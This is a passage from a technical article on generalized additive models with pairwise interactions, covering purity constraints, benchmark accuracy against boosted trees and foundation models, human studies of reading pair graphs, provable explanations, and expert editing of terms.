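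pureGAM builds in the joint distribution instead. For numerical features, it estimates the density from the training data and adds a penalty on the squared row and column averages, so the terms are only approximately pure. For categorical features, it encodes the categories so that purity is automatic. Suppose categories A, B and C make up 3/9, 4/9 and 2/9 of the cases. The column for A then contains 1 for A, 0 for B and −1.5 for C, which averages 3/9 − 3/9 = 0, and so does any multiple of it.

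Sun and colleagues also show that a weaker constraint allows more than one split. GAMI-Net, an earlier neural GA2M, requires each surface to be uncorrelated with only the two fitted curves, not every possible curve. A flat curve is uncorrelated with any surface, so the surface may keep a main effect that belongs in that curve. For the function x₁·x₂ on a triangular region, they construct two splits that satisfy GAMI-Net's rule, one with a flat curve for x₁ and the other with a flat curve for x₂.

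pureGAM had a lower error than GAMI-Net on 17 of 23 real datasets, and a lower error than the EBM on 18. It probably did better because it includes every pair and fits all its terms together, which avoids the accuracy lost by freezing the curves. Purity cannot be the cause, because it only determines how a model divides its predictions among its terms and doesn't change the lowest error the model can achieve.

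For an EBM or any other tree model, purifying after training is better. It separates the terms exactly without changing the predictions, and it lets the builder switch to new weights when the population changes, whereas pureGAM and ANOVA-TPNN fix the weights before training. A constraint during training makes more sense for neural networks, whose terms otherwise vary from run to run, but it takes a lot of computation when the model has to list every pair of features. SCAN, from the developers of ANOVA-TPNN, returned to separating the terms after training. It averages each term over 100 quantiles of each feature, which takes a few seconds for a model with 100 features, though the work doubles with every feature added to a term.

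## How much accuracy the interactions add

Pair terms halve the error on some datasets and make no measurable difference on others. The cleanest evidence comes from running the same program with and without pair terms, so that nothing else changes. Comparisons with unrestricted models give a rougher idea of how much accuracy is lost by stopping at pairs.

### The same program with and without pairs

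Koike (2026), in *BAM*, fitted EBMs and NODE-GAMs with and without interactions on six datasets, using five-fold cross-validation and no tuning. The first three rows of the table give the root-mean-square error, where lower is better. The remaining rows give the AUC, where higher is better.

| Dataset | EBM, curves only | EBM with pairs | NODE-GAM, curves only | NODE-GAM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
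| Bicycle rentals | 99.8 | 49.4 | 100.2 | 57.6 |
| California house prices | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.597 | 0.538 |
| White wine quality | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.704 | 0.685 |
| Titanic survival | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.846 | 0.844 |
| Adult (census data) | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| Diabetes | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.829 | 0.832 |

On the bicycle data, adding pairwise interactions reduced the EBM's squared error by about three quarters. NODE-GAM, which builds its shape functions differently, also improved greatly with pairs, so the gain is not limited to the EBM. XGBoost, which can use interactions of any order, had an error of 40.6. Adding pairs therefore closed about 85% of the gap in error between the EBM without interactions and XGBoost.

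Koike attributes the gain to strong interactions without naming them. The most likely pair is hour of day and working day. Commuters ride in the morning and early evening of working days, while weekend riders tend to go out around midday. An additive model can only shift Sunday's rentals up or down by the same number at every hour, so it has to predict a rush hour on Sunday morning. If 8 a.m. is busier than 2 p.m. on working days but quieter on Sundays, this is a crossover interaction, which no change of scale can remove.

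A logarithmic link might have captured part of the gain without pairwise interactions. These models add up numbers of rentals, but warm weather probably raises demand by a percentage, which means more extra rentals at busy hours. On a logarithmic scale, one curve for hour and one for temperature could represent that. The interaction between hour and temperature that Hu and colleagues found in bicycle data may come partly from the choice of scale.

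Adding pairwise interactions reduced the EBM's squared error by 29% for house prices and 9% for wine. On the Adult and Diabetes data, the AUC rose by 0.001 to 0.003, about as much as the standard deviation between folds. The Titanic data contain only 712 passengers, and the AUC's standard deviation between folds was about 0.04. One program did slightly better with interactions and the other slightly worse, so these data don't show whether interactions help.

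Pairs can help with yes/no outcomes as well as numeric ones. In one such task, based on letter recognition, Lou and colleagues found in 2013 that pairs cut the error rate from 17.8% to 8.6%.

### What pairs still miss

Park and colleagues compared an EBM with XGBoost and their own network, SCAN. They used ten random splits of each dataset and chose the settings using validation data. The first four rows again give the root-mean-square error, and the others give the AUC.

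| Dataset | EBM | SCAN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft search ranking | 0.759 | 0.744 | 0.712 |
| Yahoo search ranking | 0.775 | 0.763 | 0.731 |
| California house prices | 0.473 | 0.471 | 0.452 |
| Wine quality | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.635 |
| Customer churn | 0.846 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Letter recognition | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Dry beans | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

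XGBoost is clearly more accurate on the two ranking datasets. Its squared error is 11 to 12% lower than the EBM's, and the errors varied by only about 0.001 between splits. On churn, fraud and beans, the EBM matches XGBoost or nearly does. On letters, the EBM ranks a random negative case above a random positive one 1.2% of the time, four times as often as XGBoost, although both AUCs are close to 1.

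Interactions among three or more features may explain part of the gap on the ranking data, but probably not all of it. SCAN can represent these interactions but closed only about 30% of the gap. An unrestricted network did about as well as SCAN, scoring 0.741 on the Microsoft data and 0.768 on Yahoo. XGBoost's advantage on these data therefore seems to come partly from something other than higher-order interactions. The EBM may also have left out useful feature pairs, since the Microsoft data have more than 9,000 to choose from.

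The same problem affects a comparison in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026), which introduces MJBoost, a method that allows terms with more than two inputs. On data about the noise of aircraft wing sections, MJBoost had an error of 1.31 and the EBM 1.93. But this noise probably varies smoothly with the inputs, which puts the EBM at a disadvantage whatever the order of the interactions, because it fits flat steps. On data about the strength of concrete, both had an error of 4.12. MJBoost was also developed on these two datasets.

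A second experiment isolates the effect of interaction order by running MJBoost on artificial functions with and without a limit of two features per term. In one function of three features, the three-way term accounts for only 3% of the variance. The error (relative to the spread of the outcome) was 0.185 with the limit and 0.017 without it. In another function, the three-way term accounts for 88% of the variance, and the error was 0.948 with the limit and 0.085 without it.

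The square of the pair version's error is roughly the share of variance that pairs cannot represent, which is 0.034 for the first function and 0.90 for the second. The elevenfold difference in error on the first function therefore comes from a small term, and it is that large only because the data have almost no noise. If the noise variance were a quarter of the function's variance, the error would be about 0.53 without the three-way term and 0.50 with it, and few people would add the term for such a small improvement.

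On small datasets, allowing fewer interactions can improve predictions. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* ranked six methods on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features. An EBM with four interaction terms had an average rank of 2.3, ahead of XGBoost at 3.3. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024) also report in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* that boosting with shallow trees, which limits the order of interactions, sometimes predicts new cases better.

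### From random forests to foundation models

Lou and colleagues first claimed that GA2Ms are nearly as accurate as unrestricted models. They allowed up to 1,000 pairs, trained models on 80% of each of ten datasets, and tested them on the rest. To compare datasets, they divided each error by the error of a plain GAM.

| Average error relative to a GAM | GA2M | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Five regression datasets | 0.84 | 0.83 |
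| Five classification datasets | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Adding pairwise interactions to a GAM thus closed over 90% of its average gap with a random forest. The GA2M and the forest differed more on individual datasets. On the letters dataset, the forest's error rate was 6.2%, compared with 8.6% for the GA2M. On Gisette, which has 5,000 features, the GA2M did better, with 2.9% against 3.3%. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues used GA2Ms to model pneumonia risk and hospital readmission within 30 days.

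The competing models have since become much stronger. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a public leaderboard that anyone can add models to. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51, with 500 to 250,000 training cases each. They ran most models with default settings and with 200 random settings, and also tested a weighted combination (an ensemble) of the tuned versions. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A default random forest has a rating of 1,000, and a 400-point lead means a model should win on ten datasets out of eleven.

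*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the ratings as of October 2026. LightGBM and CatBoost are boosted-tree programs like XGBoost. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance on many other tables. It reads the labelled cases of a new dataset and makes predictions without further training.

| Method | Default settings | Tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|
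| Linear model | 861 | 988 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,173 |
| EBM | 1,192 | 1,254 |
| XGBoost | 1,209 | 1,359 |
| CatBoost | 1,361 | 1,400 |
| LightGBM | 1,184 | 1,411 |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | not listed |

The 2013 finding still holds for random forests, since even an untuned EBM has a higher rating than a tuned ensemble of forests. With default settings, XGBoost should beat the EBM on 52% of datasets, which is nearly a tie. After tuning, this rises to 65%, because tuning adds 150 points to XGBoost's rating and only 63 to the EBM's. Koike's comparison, in which the EBM with pairs beat XGBoost on house prices (0.462 against 0.469), was untuned and therefore favors the EBM more than a tuned comparison would. XGBoost won in Park and colleagues' comparison, which involved tuning.

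The EBM also compares less well with XGBoost on regression than on classification. After tuning, XGBoost should beat it on 84% of regression datasets and 59% of classification datasets. The regression figure is uncertain because it comes from only 13 datasets.

Elo ratings count wins and ignore their size, but the leaderboard also measures how far each method falls short of the best one on each dataset. This shortfall averages 20.6% for the tuned EBM, 17.8% for tuned XGBoost and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular. Replacing an EBM with boosted trees therefore gains little on average, while switching to a foundation model gains much more. The top of the leaderboard changes quickly, and by November another foundation model, LimiX-2-1016, was 27 points ahead of Kumo-Tabular, according to figures in *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

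These results don't measure how much pair terms contribute, because the leaderboard has no separate entry for an EBM without pairs. A foundation model's lead doesn't measure missing interactions either, since training on other tables can also improve its estimates of simple effects. Some benchmarks that include an EBM actually test a plain GAM. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) switched off the pairs on all 55 datasets to save computation, and acknowledges that this may understate the EBM's performance.

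### What similar accuracy can hide

Two models can have the same overall accuracy and still treat a small group of people very differently. Suppose that 20% of patients are old and, independently, 20% take a certain drug. The risk of a complication is 40% for old patients on the drug and 10% for everyone else. The best-fitting GAM misses this interaction:

| Patients | Share of all patients | True risk | GAM's prediction |
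|---|---|---|---|
| Old and on the drug | 4% | 40% | 22% |
| Only old, or only on the drug | 32% | 10% | 14% |
| Neither | 64% | 10% | 9% |

A model with a pair term would get all these risks right, yet most comparisons would show no benefit. With a cut-off at 50%, neither model predicts a complication for anyone, so both are right for 88.8% of patients. Both also have an AUC of 0.558, because the GAM ranks old patients on the drug highest and the other patients all have the same true risk. The mean squared error of the probabilities is only 2% higher for the GAM. But a doctor who relied on the GAM would tell the highest-risk patients that their risk was about half its true value.

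Correlation between features can also hide an interaction, as in the earlier example of y = x₁·x₂. Testing on randomly chosen cases won't reveal this problem because they have the same correlation as the training cases. TabArena includes only datasets for which random splits are appropriate. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, also tests models on later periods and on new groups of cases, but the results that Cheng and colleagues reproduce from it don't include an EBM.

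### Deciding whether to keep the pairs

Published results can't settle whether pairs are worthwhile on a new dataset, but a fairly short test can:

1. **Decide what gain would matter.** Halving the error in hourly bicycle rentals could change how many bicycles a company puts out. An increase of 0.001 in AUC rarely changes a decision.
2. **Choose the scale first.** For a count or a price, fit the GAM with and without a logarithmic link. A pair term is a complicated way to represent an effect that is simply proportional.
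3. **Fit three models on the same splits.** These are a GAM, the same program with pairs, and an unrestricted model. Give each a similar amount of tuning, and select the pairs again within each training set, or the test cases will influence the choice. A foundation model is a convenient unrestricted model because it does well with default settings.
4. **Compare the models split by split.** Some test sets are harder than others for every model, so the spread of the scores exaggerates the uncertainty about the difference. If the AUC varies by 0.04 between splits but pairs raise it by 0.002 to 0.004 in every one, the gain is probably real, though small. With a few hundred cases, repeat the cross-validation several times. The training sets overlap, so treat any p-value as approximate.
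5. **Check the probabilities as well as the ranking.** For a yes/no outcome, compare the squared error or log loss (a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes) alongside the AUC.
6. **Look inside the important groups.** Take the highest-ranked pairs and any that experts suspect, and divide the cases into four groups by high and low values of the two features. Compare the GAM's average prediction with the average outcome in each group, and note the number of cases. In the drug example, 1,000 test patients would include about 40 who are old and on the drug. The GAM would predict nine complications among them, and about 16 would occur.
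7. **Test on a later period or another site if possible.** This is the best available check on whether the model relies on correlations that may not last.

If the pairs make no useful difference in any of these checks, the plain GAM is the better choice. If they close most of the gap to the unrestricted model, it is best to keep the smallest set that does so. A pair that corrects a serious error in an important group is worth keeping even if it barely changes the overall score. If a large gap remains after adding many pairs, it makes sense to try smoother shape functions and more tuning before adding terms of three or more features.

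## Whether people can still inspect the model

Every pair term that improves accuracy also adds a graph that someone has to check. Lou and colleagues argued that GA2Ms stay readable because no term involves more than two features, so each term can be shown in a single picture. Radenovic and colleagues concede that surfaces are harder to visualise than curves and make the model somewhat less interpretable. The few studies with people suggest that most readers can understand one pair graph but often make mistakes when they have to combine several.

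### Reading a pair graph

A pair graph is usually a heat map, in which the colour of a cell shows what the combination adds to the score beyond the two curves. The colour therefore means little until the reader has added both main effects. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, give an example with two features, a yes/no outcome and a constant of zero:

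| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Curve for x₁, at x₁ = 5 | −0.36 |
| Curve for x₂, at x₂ = 0.5 | +0.13 |
| Cell for x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Total | +0.02 |

The total corresponds to a probability of 50.5%, so the model predicts "yes". Without the cell, the score would be −0.23 and the probability 44.3%. Hsiao and colleagues misprint the total as −0.02 and so put the case in the wrong class.

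The next check is how many cases lie in the cell. Hsiao and colleagues' model predicts where an earthquake makes wet ground slide sideways, using data from Christchurch in 2011. One region of a heat map, where shaking was strong and groundwater shallow, lowers the score by 0.7, although both conditions should make sliding more likely. Only 35 sites lie in that region, and the ground slid at two of them, compared with 42% of all sites. If the sites were independent, chance would almost never produce so large a difference. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that the soil there was of a safer type, and the model has no feature for soil type. The count shows how much evidence a cell has, but judging whether the pattern will hold elsewhere takes knowledge of the subject.

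Error bars help readers spot chance patterns, but an EBM's bars are too short. By the rough figure given earlier, a bar is about 42% of the true standard error, so a cell must lie almost five bars from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level. In the worked example, an error of only 0.05 in the cell would leave the predicted class undecided.

A model is harder to read when a feature appears in several surfaces. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a GA2M of hourly bicycle rentals in which the hour has one curve and appears in seven surfaces. To find how the prediction changes when the hour goes from 8 to 10 a.m., a reader has to add up eight differences, and the total depends on the other features. On working days, the predicted change ranged from −430 to −257 rentals for the middle 90% of cases.

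The paper proposes CALM, which replaces the surfaces with a few curves per feature and a simple rule for choosing between them. Its simplest version has one curve for the hour on working days and another for days off. The working-day curve gives a change of −353 rentals for every working day. This version is much easier to read, but part of the variation it removes is real. Its error was 73.7 rentals, compared with 54.8 for the GA2M and 100.2 for a plain GAM.

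In CALM's graphs, a feature's curve can leave out part of its effect. For example, if the model switches to a different temperature curve at 7 a.m., moving the hour past 7 also changes temperature's contribution to the prediction, which the hour's curve doesn't show. CALM marks such points with a dotted line and an arrow showing the direction of the hidden jump.

### Studies with people

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, asked twelve doctors at a German university hospital to check a GA2M. The model uses data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. It has 34 curves and 34 surfaces, and the doctors examined four of each. They watched a ten-minute video first and could read values by moving a mouse over the graphs.

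| Task | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read off a risk, or find values that give a stated risk | 192 | 91% correct |
| Judge yes/no statements about the graph | 360 | 83% correct |
| Rate their own understanding | 96 | Median "certain", the sixth of seven levels |
| Decide whether the model should include the term | 96 | Agreement no better than chance |

Someone who knew about two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 83%, because half the guesses on yes/no statements would be right. The doctors did about as well on surfaces as on curves. Their most frequent complaints about the surfaces were that they showed only weak signals without sharp borders, and that risks fluctuated with small changes in the inputs. Most surfaces looked faint partly because the team drew them on the same risk scale as the curves.

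The doctors' disagreement about which terms to keep is more worrying for anyone who relies on expert review. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.01. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some accepted most graphs and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others accepted only graphs that matched their medical knowledge.

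This study is good evidence that doctors can read a single pair graph, but no question involved more than one graph. The team also left out the histograms and confidence intervals to keep the test simple, so the doctors could not check how much data supported a cell.

CALM's developers tested the harder task of combining graphs. They asked 25 people, from novices to machine learning experts, how changing the hour would affect predicted bicycle rentals. Participants answered first from CALM's curves and then from a GA2M's curve and heat maps. They got 54% of the answers right with CALM and 34% with the GA2M. The gap was widest on a question about how long the prediction would take to fall by 50 rentals, which 40% answered correctly with CALM and 12% with the GA2M. The 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert did no better than the whole group with the GA2M, scoring 31%, though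 they scored 65% with CALM.

The comparison favours CALM in one respect, because participants had practised on five warm-up questions with CALM's graphs but not with heat maps. It also rests on two questions about one feature in one dataset. Even so, a score of 34% among people who mostly knew the field is low enough to raise doubt about whether readers routinely add up surfaces correctly.

Neither study asked people to find a deliberate error in a model, and neither measured whether inspection leads to better decisions. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) asked 57 people how much mental effort different shape plots required, but self-reported effort doesn't show whether a reader would catch a mistake. The case for inspecting GA2Ms therefore rests mostly on examples in which their developers found something odd.

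### Simpler surfaces

Koike objects that being able to plot a surface is not enough. The surfaces that EBMs and NODE-GAMs learn often have irregular contours and sudden local changes, so an expert can't compare them with what is known about the subject. Koike's bivariate additive model (BAM) allows only one shape, a single bump or dip over two features:

f(z₁, z₂) = a·exp(−(u₁² + u₂²)/2)

Here a is the height, which is negative for a dip. The values u₁ and u₂ are distances from the centre along two perpendicular axes, each divided by a width. The axes can be rotated, and each axis can have a different width on either side of the centre. Eight numbers therefore describe a term completely (one height, two coordinates for the centre, one angle and four widths), compared with 4,096 for a default EBM surface.

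BAM has no separate curves for single features. Its standard version adds up 15 bumps and a constant. It selects the two features for each bump during training, much as NODE-GAM does. If it selects the same feature for both inputs, the bump becomes a curve. Because the result depends on the random starting values, Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the one with the lowest training error.

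A smaller BAM for survival on the Titanic has only three bumps. For one passenger, the constant and the three bumps give

−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.920

which is a 12.8% chance of survival. The second bump, a dip centred on older passengers in third class, accounts for almost all of the score. The passenger died. A historian could easily check this reasoning, since reports of the disaster also describe low survival among adults in the lower class.

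The table compares BAM with a linear model and with the EBM results reported earlier. The first three rows give the root-mean-square error, where lower is better, and the others give the AUC.

| Dataset | Linear | BAM, 15 bumps | EBM, curves only | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 141.9 | 66.0 | 99.8 | 49.4 |
| California house prices | 0.728 | 0.589 | 0.550 | 0.462 |
| White wine quality | 0.755 | 0.721 | 0.698 | 0.667 |
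| Titanic survival | 0.855 | 0.869 | 0.857 | 0.865 |
| Adult (census data) | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.831 |

BAM works well on the bicycle data, where it achieves about two thirds of the improvement that the EBM gets from pairs. On the Titanic data, the differences are well within the noise. On the other four datasets, BAM is less accurate than an EBM without pairs, and on Diabetes it is no better than a linear model. On those four, a plain GAM would be more accurate and have no surfaces.

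Fifteen simple bumps can also add up to a complicated model. If several share a feature, a reader has to combine them to find that feature's effect, and each bump mixes main effects with interaction unless someone purifies it. Koike shows that the graphs look simpler than an EBM's but didn't test whether people read them more accurately.

### Proving which features settle a prediction

Someone affected by a decision may care more about which features settled it than about the graphs. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction. As long as those features keep their values, no permitted change in the others can alter the predicted class. Software can check a proposed set with a verification query, a request to prove that the network's output stays on the same side of the cut-off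 for every permitted change in the other features.

In a purely additive network, finding the smallest set is fairly easy because each feature's worst effect is independent of the others. Suppose a case has a score of 1.0, and changing its four features could lower the score by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The first three together can lower it by 0.9, which leaves the score positive, so fixing only the fourth feature guarantees the prediction. Earlier work showed that the number of queries needed grows only linearly in such networks.

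With interactions, the harm from freeing one feature depends on which others are also free, so the software can't rank features one at a time. Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of features to hold fixed is as hard as it is for an unrestricted network, even when each term is limited to some constant number of features. Under standard assumptions, the worst case needs exponentially many queries. As stated, the theorem guarantees this for some constant limit, which may be higher than two.

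Refaeli and colleagues describe two restrictions that bring the number of rounds of queries back to linear. The first is a stricter definition of a guarantee, called strong sufficiency. In their example, three yes/no features have the values 1, 0 and 1, and the score is the sum of a term for x₁ and x₂ and a term for x₂ and x₃. With x₁ and x₃ fixed, there are two possibilities:

| Value of x₂ | Term for x₁ and x₂ | Term for x₂ and x₃ | Score |
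|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is positive either way, so x₁ and x₃ guarantee the prediction. The test for strong sufficiency takes the worst case for each term separately, even if this requires contradictory values of x₂. The worst total is then −2 − 2 = −4, so x₁ and x₃ are not strongly sufficient. Any set that passes the test does guarantee the prediction, but it may be larger than necessary.

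The second restriction applies to the model. The method groups terms that share a feature and keeps merging groups until no feature belongs to more than one. In the example, all three features end up in the same group. The worst cases of different groups can't conflict, so the method finds the smallest set under the ordinary definition. This is practical only if the groups stay small, which limits the choice of pairs. For instance, the pairs (x₁, x₂), (x₂, x₃) and (x₃, x₄) form one group of four features.

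The next table shows the average number of features per explanation and the average time to find one. The model with all pairs uses strong sufficiency, and the sparse model limits the size of the groups.

| Dataset | Curves only | All pairs | Sparse pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 1.7 features, 2 s | 4.0 features, 61 s | 2.8 features, 243 s |
| California house prices | 1.2 features, 6 s | 1.6 features, 72 s | 1.3 features, 50 s |
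| COMPAS | 3.7 features, 4 s | 6.6 features, 26 s | 2.6 features, 40 s |
| Heart disease | 2.9 features, 1 s | 3.8 features, 131 s | 2.5 features, 183 s |

Pairs improved accuracy on the first three datasets and made no difference on the fourth. Refaeli and colleagues also compared their methods with two that start from all the features and drop one at a time while the guarantee holds. With sparse pairs, the new method found smaller sets on average on all nine datasets and was fastest on seven. With strong sufficiency, it found the smallest sets on only four. In a sparse model of bicycle rentals with terms of up to four features, the method finished within an hour in only 32% of cases.

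These guarantees are narrow because, in the main experiments, continuous features could change by at most 0.1 standard deviations. When Refaeli and colleagues allowed the full range of values in the heart disease data, the average explanation under strong sufficiency grew from 29% of the features to 61%. The hardness result doesn't make the addition in the worked example above any harder. It matters to someone who has promised customers or regulators a provably minimal reason for each decision.

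### Removing and editing terms

Rich Caruana and colleagues say in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that being able to edit a model matters in medicine. Their pneumonia model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, probably because hospitals treated them more intensively. In an additive model, an expert who sees an effect like this can delete it or redraw its curve, which is impossible in a random forest.

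Hsiao and colleagues edited their earthquake model in this way. The original EBM had a curve for each of its five features and a surface for each of the ten possible pairs. They replaced the curves for groundwater depth, strength of shaking and distance to the nearest river with curves that move in one direction only. For each of the three surfaces that pair these features, they added the two redrawn curves and rescaled the sum to the surface's original range. They then replaced the cells where this new surface differed from the original by more than 40% of that range. This changed about 12% of the 900 cells in the surface for groundwater and shaking.

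Accuracy on test sites fell from 80% to 75%, and the AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions but introduced 109 new errors, most of them false alarms. At one site near a river, where the ground didn't slide despite strong shaking, the edits changed the contribution of the surface for river distance and shaking from −3.7 to +3.2, and a correct prediction became a false alarm. Hsiao and colleagues consider the new reasoning more trustworthy because it is consistent with physics. That is a fair argument if the model will be used where the soil is different, but they tested it only on Christchurch.

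The repair may have caused some of the damage, because it replaced cells in the surfaces with the sum of the two main-effect curves. That sum contains no interaction, and the model already adds both curves separately, so the replaced cells count the main effects twice. If an expert believes a combination has no special effect, the natural value for that cell in a purified model is zero.

Editing one term by hand leaves every other term unchanged. This makes the edit easy to check, but the other terms were fitted alongside the old version and may still compensate for it. Deleting a feature's curve also doesn't remove the feature from the model, because it still affects predictions through its interaction surfaces.

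Refitting the model after a deletion has the opposite problem, because correlated features can take over the deleted effect. In the earlier example of x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.9, deleting x₂ and refitting would raise the slope for x₁ from 1 to 1.9, so the graph for x₁ would now include most of the effect of x₂.

This matters most for sensitive features such as race. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared two versions of an EBM without pairwise interactions on data about reoffending. Their overall losses differed by only 0.5%, but one version showed clear effects of race and the other showed almost none, probably because it had captured the effect through correlated features. When the team removed race from the first version and retrained it, the overall loss rose by only 0.1%, which would have hidden a 6% rise in the loss for Asian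 defendants. The 6% figure is uncertain because there were only 31 Asian defendants. Zhang and colleagues urge restraint in calling additive models suitable for safety-critical uses, partly because correlated features allow such different explanations.

Experts can also choose the terms and then refit the model. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM to imitate a neural network that adjusts a wind farm's output to help balance the electricity grid. The full EBM had five curves and ten surfaces, while the version based on expert input had one curve and six surfaces.

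One of the deleted curves reduced the farm's output further if the farm had already produced less than scheduled in the current 15 minutes. That makes sense if the farm is holding back power, but not if the wind is weaker than forecast. The team replaced the curve with a surface that depends on both the shortfall and the forecast error, which can distinguish the two situations. A pair term can therefore be easier to justify than a curve.

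In simulations based on real data, the average cost of deviating from the schedule was €0.36 per megawatt of capacity in each 15-minute period with the full EBM and €0.63 with the simpler expert version. It was €3.22 without any control and €1.47 with a simple price rule common in the industry. The expert version therefore achieved most of the full model's savings.

When several models fit the data about equally well, an expert can sometimes get a more plausible shape with almost no loss of accuracy. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) approximates the whole set of nearly equally accurate GAMs, so users can look for one whose curves they accept. None of these approaches determines who should decide, and the doctors' near-total disagreement suggests that a single reviewer's edits would largely reflect their own standards. Two reviewers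 should therefore judge the terms independently, and the builder should record the reason for each edit and its effect on test error.

### Limits a builder can set

Limiting the number of pairs is the most obvious step, and it often reduces performance only slightly. Hegselmann and colleagues cut their model from all 561 possible surfaces to 34, and the AUC fell only from 0.852 to 0.850. Limiting how many surfaces share a feature may help readers even more, since they seem to fail at combining graphs. If no feature appears in more than one pair, a reader needs at most one curve and one surface to see a feature's whole effect. The groups in Refaeli and colleagues' method then contain at most two features.

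Each term should normally include no more than two features. A three-feature term needs a separate heat map for each value of the third feature, which is manageable if that feature only separates working days from days off, but not if it is a continuous measurement. CALM can show some three-way interactions as curves, such as a curve for the hour on working days in the second year of the data. But each extra condition can double the number of curves, and CALM's developers found that eight curves for one feature were too many to read at a glance.

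Smoother surfaces and fewer bins make patterns easier to compare with expert knowledge. Hegselmann and colleagues used the default of 256 bins and found that some were too narrow to see on the screen. A model builder can reduce the number of bins until the test error starts to rise. Giving surfaces their own clearly labelled colour scale would also make weak patterns visible.

Requiring a minimum number of cases per cell protects readers from patterns with little support. If each cell is estimated on its own, the standard error of its log-odds for a yes/no outcome is roughly 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), where n is the number of cases and p the risk. Keeping this to 0.5 or less takes 16 cases at a risk of 50%, about 44 at 10% and about 200 at 2%. With 10,000 cases spread evenly and a risk of 10%, that allows roughly 15 bins per feature. Real data are rarely spread evenly, so the builder should merge sparse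 cells with their neighbours or grey them out in the graph. Greying out a cell doesn't change the model's predictions, so the software should also warn users when a new case falls there.
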